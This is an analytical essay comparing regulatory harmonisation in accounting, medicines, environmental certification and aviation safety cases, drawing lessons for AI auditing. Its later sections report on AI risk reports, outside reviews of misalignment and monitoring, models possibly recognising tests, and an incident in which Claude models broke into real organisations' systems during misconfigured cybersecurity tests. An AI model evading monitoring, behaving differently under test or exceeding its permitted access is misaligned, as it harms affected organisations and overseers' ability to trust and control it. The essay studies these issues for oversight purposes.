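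The EU regulation also required governments to make sure companies complied, but it didn't specify how. Some governments set up new agencies or started choosing accounts to review instead of waiting for complaints, while others changed little. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, used these differences to investigate why liquidity had risen. They surveyed regulators and accountants about enforcement and combined the answers with quarterly trading data from 56 countries for 2001 to 2009. Five countries had tightened enforcement substantially as they adopted IFRS: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and Norway, which isn't in the EU but follows its financial market rules.

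Several EU laws on financial markets, including one on insider trading, also took effect in these years. To rule them out as the cause, the researchers used the fact that companies end their accounting years in different months. A company whose year ended in December finished its first compulsory IFRS year at the end of 2005, while one whose year ended in June finished six months later. A new insider-trading law would have affected both companies' shares at once. If liquidity improved for each company only after its own year-end, the cause was probably related to the accounts.

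That method can't separate the effects of new accounting rules from those of new enforcement where a country introduced both together. Christensen and colleagues compared groups of companies to separate them. The percentages in the table come from an index that combines four measures of trading costs.

| Companies | New accounting rules? | Tighter enforcement? | Change in liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
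| In the five countries | Yes, for most | Yes | Up 18–23% |
| In the five countries, already using IFRS by choice | No | Yes | Up by a similar amount |
| In other EU countries | Yes | Not at the time | No clear change |
| In IFRS countries outside the EU | Yes | Not at the time | No clear change |
| In IFRS countries that tightened enforcement at another time | No | Yes | Up 16% |
| In Japan, which had not adopted IFRS | No | Yes | Up 15% |

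Companies that had chosen IFRS before 2005 are the most informative group, because their accounting rules barely changed when IFRS became compulsory. Their shares still became easier to trade, but only in the five countries. If the main benefit had come from being able to compare companies' accounts, these companies should have gained in every country that adopted IFRS.

In Germany, tighter enforcement meant that a new panel reviewed about 130 companies in each of its first two years, roughly 15% of those listed. It found errors in about a third of them and made the errors public. As in the Gujarat audit trial, much seems to have depended on whether anyone independent checked the record.

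### The dispute over enforcement

Christensen and colleagues concluded that IFRS was unlikely to be an important cause of the rise in liquidity. *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, a published discussion of their paper, argues from the same evidence that shared rules and enforcement were both necessary, since the largest gains came where countries changed both.

Leuz replies that if IFRS and tighter enforcement had worked together, companies new to IFRS should have gained more than those already using it, and they didn't. But he also says the paper doesn't prove that enforcement caused the gains, because governments that tightened it may have made other reforms at the same time. Germany, for example, also tightened its rules on auditing. The researchers also had to judge which changes in enforcement were substantial. They left out Denmark, which set up a new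 enforcement body in 2005 but had already been selecting accounts to review.

Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024) challenge the result more directly in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*. They reproduced the 2013 findings with the original method, then repeated the analysis with a shorter period (2005 to 2007), a broader measure of trading costs and newer statistical methods. The new analysis found that liquidity rose by 41% in the five countries and by 19% in the other EU countries. With an index closer to the original one, the gains were 18% and 11%. Liquidity rose most for the shares that had been hardest to trade, as one would expect if better accounts helped the companies that investors knew least about.

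This is good but incomplete evidence that the shared rules had some effect by themselves. Bonsall and colleagues found no overall gain outside the EU, where companies adopted the same rules. Some of the other EU countries may also have tightened enforcement too gradually for anyone to count it. However, liquidity also rose in EU countries with weaker regulators, where gradual tightening seems less likely.

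Some companies avoided the new rules by leaving regulated exchanges. Hitz, Lehmann and Kaumanns found in *A missing link* that the number of listed companies fell in countries that adopted IFRS, compared with those that didn't, partly because of these departures. If the companies that left had the least informative accounts, average liquidity among the rest would be higher even if no company's accounts improved. Hitz and colleagues estimate that departures explain part of the earlier findings. The same kind of selection may distort New York's published bias audits.

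Leuz doubts that more studies of the same event will settle the argument, because they share the same problem. He recommends introducing rules in stages, ideally in an arbitrary order, as an American share market did when it phased in a rule by companies' ticker symbols. He concedes that companies may find this unfair. The EU's duties on hiring tools will begin for every developer on the same day, which will make their effect hard to measure.

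### When the United States accepted foreign accounts

Foreign companies listed in the US used to have to add a reconciliation to their accounts, showing how the figures would differ under American rules. In November 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped this requirement for companies that used IFRS, which provided a test of recognition.

*Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP* (Kim, Li and Li, 2012) compared 78 of these companies with 162 foreign companies that the change didn't affect. It found no sign that shares became harder to trade, even for companies whose profits had differed most between the two sets of rules. Investors may have thought the two sets equally good, or cared more about a company's reasons to report honestly than about the rules it used.

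Recognition reduced depth in the invented example of regimes A, B and C because C required only four sentences. Here both regimes required detailed accounts, so investors had less to lose. The result supports accepting a foreign record of similar depth, but only weakly supports accepting a much thinner one.

All 78 companies stopped publishing the reconciliation once it became optional, which is evidence against the idea that companies keep giving everyone the fullest record they have ever had to write. The loss may have mattered to some investors. Kim, Pinto and Sul found in *The impact of SEC reporting changes on information acquisition and market dynamics* that, after the change, investors opened fewer of these companies' annual American filings in cases where the filings came out well after the results at home.

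### One dossier for medicines

Drug regulators harmonised the format of applications, but each still made its own decisions on them. In 2000 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies, agreed on the five-module Common Technical Document. The last column of the table suggests a rough counterpart for a hiring tool.

| Module | Contents | Same for every regulator? | Counterpart for a hiring tool |
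|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, proposed label and other local documents | No | Declarations and notices that each law requires |
| 2 | Summaries of the evidence in the other modules | Yes | Summary of risks and test results |
| 3 | Ingredients, manufacture and stability | Yes | Training data, versions and changes |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Yes | Tests on past or invented applications |
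| 5 | Studies in people | Yes | Results from real hiring |

The format determines where a company puts a study, but not which studies it has to do. Separate ICH guidelines cover many of the methods, such as how to run a clinical trial, and each regulator can still ask for more. Regulators can also examine the same evidence at different depths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely obtains data on individual patients and reruns the analysis, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied more on the company's analysis.

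### Did the dossier speed up applications?

Even with a shared dossier, companies apply to some regulators months after others. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* gives the median delays for 2022, counted from the day the company applied to the first regulator to approve the medicine. The EMA received applications 66 days later, Japan 71, Canada 205, Australia 229 and Switzerland 270. All five accept the common format, so it can't explain why the delay was about four times as long for Switzerland as for the EU. Companies may apply first where they expect to sell most.

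Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues (2025) compared ten emerging markets, including China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, before and after each became involved in the ICH. They report in *Harmonizing health* that involvement was associated with shorter delays. These figures don't isolate the effect of the dossier, because ICH involvement brings a country much more than a file format, and companies may have applied sooner in growing markets anyway. The data come from 14 multinational drug companies, and most of the team work for the drug company Sanofi.

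Even with a common dossier, separate reviews can take a long time. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* covers 17 drugs that both agencies approved, some of them before the common dossier existed. The FDA approved 15 first, and the median American approval came 363 days before the European one. Much of the gap came from the FDA's shorter reviews, which took a median of about 270 fewer days. Some patients could have been spared that wait if the regulators had accepted each other's decisions.

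### Same evidence, different decisions

American and European regulators usually agree on whether to approve a drug. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016*, Kashoki and colleagues (2020) found agreement in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on whether they counted first or final decisions. When the agencies disagreed, it was usually because they drew different conclusions about how well the drug worked, sometimes from the same data.

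Regulators disagree more often about how certain the evidence is. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 cancer treatments that the FDA approved early, on condition that the companies later confirmed the benefit. By January 2025 the EU had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. The EU used its own early route for 20 of its 28 approvals, Australia for 15 of its 20, and Japan for one of its 15. Japan's other approvals were standard.

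The missing approvals may not be refusals, because the researchers counted a drug as unapproved if they found no record of approval, which would include drugs that nobody had applied to sell in that country. Their comparison of the approved drugs is more useful. The regulators mostly relied on the same trials and the same main measure of benefit, but the EMA often used later results, with a median of 136 more days of data than the FDA had. The extra data could matter because most of these trials had fewer than 200 patients.

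Kim, Urushihara and colleagues call for regulators to harmonise how much evidence they require, so that patients get new drugs sooner. Their results could equally support letting each regulator keep its own requirements. If the EMA had accepted the FDA's threshold, European patients might have received the drug before anyone examined the later data.

The FDA and EMA reached opposite decisions on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Biogen submitted two large trials that had both stopped early because they seemed unlikely to succeed. The drug did reduce amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2021 the FDA accepted this as a sign of likely benefit and approved the drug, on condition that Biogen confirm the benefit later. The EMA found too little evidence that removing amyloid helped patients, worried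 about side effects in the brain, and concluded that the benefits didn't outweigh the risks.

A common form couldn't have settled that argument, and it didn't stop the second regulator from objecting. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, three regulators using one form were no better than a single regulator because they also interpreted the answers the same way. The drug agencies share a form but interpret the answers independently, so a second agency can still catch what the first one missed. This doesn't help if the evidence that would reveal a fault isn't in the dossier.

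### Certificates for environmental management

ISO 14001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) already called it the world's dominant standard of its kind. The standard sets no limit on emissions. A factory sets its own targets, writes procedures, trains staff and checks its progress, and an outside auditor can then certify the system. ISO/IEC 42001 takes much the same approach.

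Certified factories may be cleaner because clean factories are more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash (2005) tried to correct for this in a study of nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They took account of each facility's past compliance and estimated how certified facilities would have done without the certificate. Certification was associated with better compliance with the law. Their companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. This result is rather surprising because the standard has weak monitoring and penalties, the "weak swords" of the title.

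Other researchers have been less optimistic. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* lists studies on both sides and notes that most facilities that adopt all or part of such a system never have it certified. When certified and uncertified factories are compared, the uncertified group may therefore include some well-run ones, which would make the certificate look less useful than the system behind it.

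Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, help to explain the mixed results. They compared facilities that held the same certificate and found that those that had implemented the standard thoroughly performed better than those that had implemented it poorly.

This is compatible with Potoski and Prakash's findings. Suppose 60 of 100 certified factories follow the standard and cut their emissions by 10%, while the other 40 only keep the paperwork in order and cut nothing. The average cut is 6%, so a study would find that certification reduces emissions. But a customer who expected a 6% cut from any particular factory would be wrong, because each factory cut either 10% or nothing.

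In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail and Leuz found a similar division among companies that chose to adopt international accounting standards. "Serious" adopters changed their reporting more broadly, while "label" adopters changed little else. Only the serious adopters gained liquidity and could raise capital more cheaply. The theory of decoupling thus describes some companies in both fields, but not every certificate is empty.

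### How far the comparisons carry to AI

Accountants, drug regulators and environmental inspectors had mostly agreed on how to take measurements before they adopted common forms. Accountants could check a company's cash against its bank statements long before IFRS existed. Drug regulators had relied on clinical trials for decades, and the ICH spent much of the 1990s on methods before it agreed on the dossier. AI regulators are trying to settle measurement methods and forms at the same time. The European standards on bias and accuracy are still unfinished, and experts have no agreed test for hidden objectives.

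The accounting evidence therefore applies best to facts about AI that an inspector can recheck, such as whether a company ran a test or whether its impact ratio follows from its data. It applies less well to claims that a model is safe, because competent inspectors might disagree about how to check them. Where checking is possible, the German panel's method would help a small authority. One official in each EU country would have about seven hours a year for each developer of high-risk AI. If these officials examined only 15% of developers each year, they would have about 48 hours for each, which might be enough to rerun a bias test. If they chose some of the developers at random, no developer could count on being left out.

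The medicines comparison supports common headings more than common tests. A developer can retrain a hiring tool every month, whereas an approved drug remains the same compound, and a test that was difficult for one generation of models may be too easy for the next. If a form names a particular benchmark, developers could soon be reporting perfect scores that are uninformative. A heading such as "tests on different groups of applicants" would stay useful for longer, and each regulator could decide what evidence to accept under it.

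Separate judgement also depends on the authorities reading the file. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has read the dossier, but the developer of a hiring tool will check its own file before selling the tool in the EU. If three authorities share a format and none of them reads the file, having three of them doesn't make a fault more likely to be caught.

Researchers could compare ISO 14001 certificates with government data on emissions and violations, which didn't depend on what factories wrote in their management records. No comparable public data exist on the harm done by AI systems, so researchers would have little to compare ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with. New York's impact ratios are the closest equivalent, but few employers have published them.

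## Cases in which complete paperwork missed the danger

Accident inquiries and court judgments show how people come to approve a file that is wrong about something deadly, because investigators read the file, question the people who wrote it and compare both with what happened. Averages for certified factories or listed companies don't show this. But inquiries and judgments don't show how often such failures happen, because there is no inquiry when an engineer reads an aircraft's safety file and replaces a pipe in time to prevent a crash. Investigators also know which page mattered, unlike the people who had the file beforehand.

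### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to investigate. His inquiry took about 20 months and examined many thousands of documents, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a duct carrying very hot air from the engines.

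The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two stages of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's project team did the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The finished safety case listed the fire hazard that destroyed one of the aircraft, XV230, as H73, but rated such a fire as improbable and the risk as tolerable.

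That rating was based on very little evidence. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", H73 among them, but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. The project team then rated the remaining hazards on inadequate evidence, and QinetiQ supported the result without having read BAE's reports. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave called the file "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, so the file became a formality.

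An inspector who checked only that every hazard had an entry would have passed this file. Three organisations were responsible for it, and each seems to have relied on another to check it. Convergence did not contribute to the failure, since no other regime used the file, but regulators who share a record could easily rely on each other in the same way.

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written mostly by the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) summarises the government's response, which included a new military aviation authority.

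### One certificate for breast implants across the EU

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants from industrial silicone while its documents described an approved medical grade. TÜV Rheinland, the German certification company that served as PIP's notified body, assessed the design file and audited the quality system. Its certificate allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the EU. Surgeons and patients in Germany relied on the certificate, and no German authority had to approve the implants separately.

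TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010, after surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries.

Elisabeth Schmitt received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, by which time PIP was insolvent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). She argued that TÜV could have found the fraud by checking delivery notes and invoices, because PIP hadn't bought enough approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

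The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but that it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply. That condition is rather circular when fraud is hidden, because a certifier that sees only documents the company has prepared may never get such evidence.

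The court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the people who end up with the device. But it left national courts to decide whether those people could sue the certifier, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. Those courts had already disagreed about what certifiers had to check, according to *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (2017). The disagreement continued after the ruling, with Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejecting Schmitt's claim in June 2017 and an appeal court in Paris holding in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. A patient's chance of compensation from the certifier therefore depended on where she sued, even though the certificate was valid throughout the EU.

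Recognition made this failure larger, because TÜV's certificate let PIP sell in every member state and left other certifiers no reason to visit the factory. The US Food and Drug Administration, which didn't accept the European certificate, inspected the same factory in 2000 because PIP wanted to sell saline implants in America. It found serious manufacturing failings and sent PIP a warning letter. The letter concerned a different product, so it didn't reveal the industrial silicone, but it should have prompted a European certifier to look harder. PIP sold silicone implants in Europe for another ten years.

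A second European certifier might not have helped if it had also scheduled its visits in advance and read the same documents. One unannounced visit would probably have helped more than several extra certificates. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

A developer could deceive an AI auditor in much the same way, by documenting a licensed dataset and training its model on something else. The counterpart of PIP's invoices might be storage logs, which record the files a training run read. An auditor who sees only the data team's description would have no reason to ask for the logs.

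### The Boeing 737 MAX and the authorities that relied on the FAA

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent false readings to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor was enough to activate it.

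During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need did not. Boeing had also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

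The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel found in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. Information about the software was scattered across several documents and reached separate groups of officials, who had difficulty understanding the whole from the parts they saw. The panel also found that the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees and knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The FAA office that supervised about 1,500 of these employees had about 45 staff.

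Authorities abroad had even less information. Under agreements with the United States, they examine selected parts of an American airliner themselves and accept the FAA's findings on the rest. This avoids much duplicated work and has gone well for most aircraft. Commercial flying became much safer during the decades when authorities relied on one another this way. But with MCAS, nearly all the other regulators also lacked the information that was left out of the FAA's file.

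Some aviation authorities still formed their own view of the Boeing 737 MAX. Before either crash, Brazil's authority listed MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, among the differences that pilots moving to the new model should learn about. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency then refused to rely on the FAA for the aircraft's return to service. It approved Boeing's design changes itself, reviewed flight controls well beyond MCAS, and ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. It cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. The two agencies agreed on most of the changes, but the European agency also let pilots switch off a distracting false stall warning, temporarily banned the autopilot for some high-precision landings, and got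 Boeing to agree to make the sensor system more resilient later. It is debatable whether these additional measures justified ten more weeks on the ground, but a review of the FAA's paperwork alone probably would not have produced them.

A completely separate first review might still have missed part of the problem. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond within a few seconds. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. In the Indonesian crash, the pilots faced several alarms at once, which Boeing had not simulated in its tests of this failure. Any regulator using the same guidelines would have been inclined to accept Boeing's assumptions. This is the closest example in these inquiries to the shared blind spot that theory predicts.

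### A long report on misalignment

No inquiry of this kind has examined a frontier AI company, so the nearest equivalent is an outside review of a company's own safety report. Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with goals its developers didn't intend would use its access to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated that risk as low, up from very low in the previous report.

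The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful work unnoticed. Others are that known misalignment should cause little harm, that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop some of the harm.

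The claim about undetected misalignment shows how much such an argument depends on judgement. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four sub-claims, none stronger than "unlikely", about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 20% suspicion and each argument halves the odds. Four independent arguments reduce the suspicion to about 1.5%. If the four tend to be wrong together, so that they count as one argument, it falls only to 11%. This could happen if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists among the limitations.

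METR reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and had no wider access to the company's systems. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on an internal Anthropic review, written answers and interviews with staff.

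The three reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe of this kind. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a long, concealed plan is not very dangerous even if its goals are bad. But that reason weakens as models become more capable, and a rating of "low" doesn't show that it has weakened.

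Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have had the right rating but too much confidence in one of the reasons for it.

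This differs from the Nimrod case because Anthropic's report is long, states its limitations and apparently gave its reviewers enough information to disagree with it. But some of its claims are hard to check because there is no agreed test for hidden objectives. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

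Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic disclosed that a misuse filter for chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. It revised its earlier rating of that risk, which had been too favourable. Outside readers could not have found the gap in the earlier documentation because its writers didn't know about it.

### Assessors inside the companies

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team much better access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company would rather let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. It counts evaluators as independent only if, among other things, they hold no equity in Anthropic.

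Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, desks and internal tools, roughly similar to those of the company's own risk assessment staff. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

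These terms are much better than the ones for the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked from publication. It didn't block the review and made no redactions. But a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more cautiously, and nobody can measure that effect from the published text.

METR's next publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers move faster, a serious reason when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Anthropic could redact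 any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it had announced in October. It is still unclear how the narrower categories announced then will work.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Agreed scopes are a sensible way to divide the work, but they also mean an assessor may come across a fault it has no mandate to examine.

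Embedded assessors may see evidence at depth 3 while the public gets something closer to depth 1, a conclusion from people it has to trust. The Illinois audits will have a similar gap. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and the redacted assessment supports her, since another research group can't check METR's reasoning without the evidence. Access alone may not be enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

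METR will now be inside both companies, so it could notice that one has solved a problem the other is still struggling with, or that the two use the same word for different tests. It could also carry a mistaken method from one to the other, which is a reason for OpenAI to have three other assessors.

### What detailed records let people find

The long files in these cases were still useful, because the inquiries depended on them. Haddon-Cave could trace H73 through the safety case and establish who had left it open and who had signed it off. The 737 MAX investigators could compare what Boeing knew about MCAS with what it had sent to the FAA. These findings came too late for the people on board, but they made it harder for the organisations involved to blame the pilots or bad luck.

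The AI reviews are better examples because reviewers found faults before any catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff, in which METR noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected that the argument did not account for a large acceleration of research before full automation.

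If METR had had only Anthropic's report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The miscount was visible because the evidence was detailed, and METR's separate tests kept the error from determining its conclusion.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about part of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had the private version of the report and extensive other data. The review was valuable because a second reader applied the company's threshold independently, much as the European drug agency reads the same dossier as the American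 one and sometimes reaches a different answer.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal a fault before the outsider reads it. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Someone had misconfigured the tests, so the models had internet access even though they had been told they didn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

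Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic could not have done any of this if it had kept only summaries of its test results. An honest, detailed incident report can still be incomplete, as the July account was. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but METR could not have taken it into account when it reviewed that model's risks in the spring.

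### Failures of sharing and failures of paperwork

The table separates what went wrong in each case from what sharing or recognition added. The third column is less certain than the rest because it is a judgement about something that didn't happen.

| Case | What went wrong | Would separate files have had the same fault? | What sharing or recognition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Nobody properly checked the ratings | Yes | Nothing |
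| PIP implants | The company lied, and the certifier came by appointment | Probably, if every certifier had worked that way | One certificate opened the whole EU market |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Key officials didn't know how powerful MCAS had become; the guidelines on pilots' reactions were wrong | Partly | Most authorities abroad relied on the FAA's review |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The evidence was too weak to rule out misalignment | Yes | Nothing |

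None of the four cases clearly shows a common form hiding a danger by leaving out a question. The mistaken guideline on pilots' reactions comes closest, but it was a shared method of assessment, not a shared form. PIP and the 737 MAX are cases of recognition. In both, an authority went to the product instead of just asking for another file. American authorities inspected PIP's factory, and European authorities conducted flight tests of the 737 MAX.

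A common form might even have helped with the 737 MAX. If every authority had received the same short list of changes to safety-critical functions, with old and new values side by side, the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would have been on one line. Brazilian or European engineers might then have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. Annex IV requires developers to describe changes to an AI system, but not to show the old and new values side by side.
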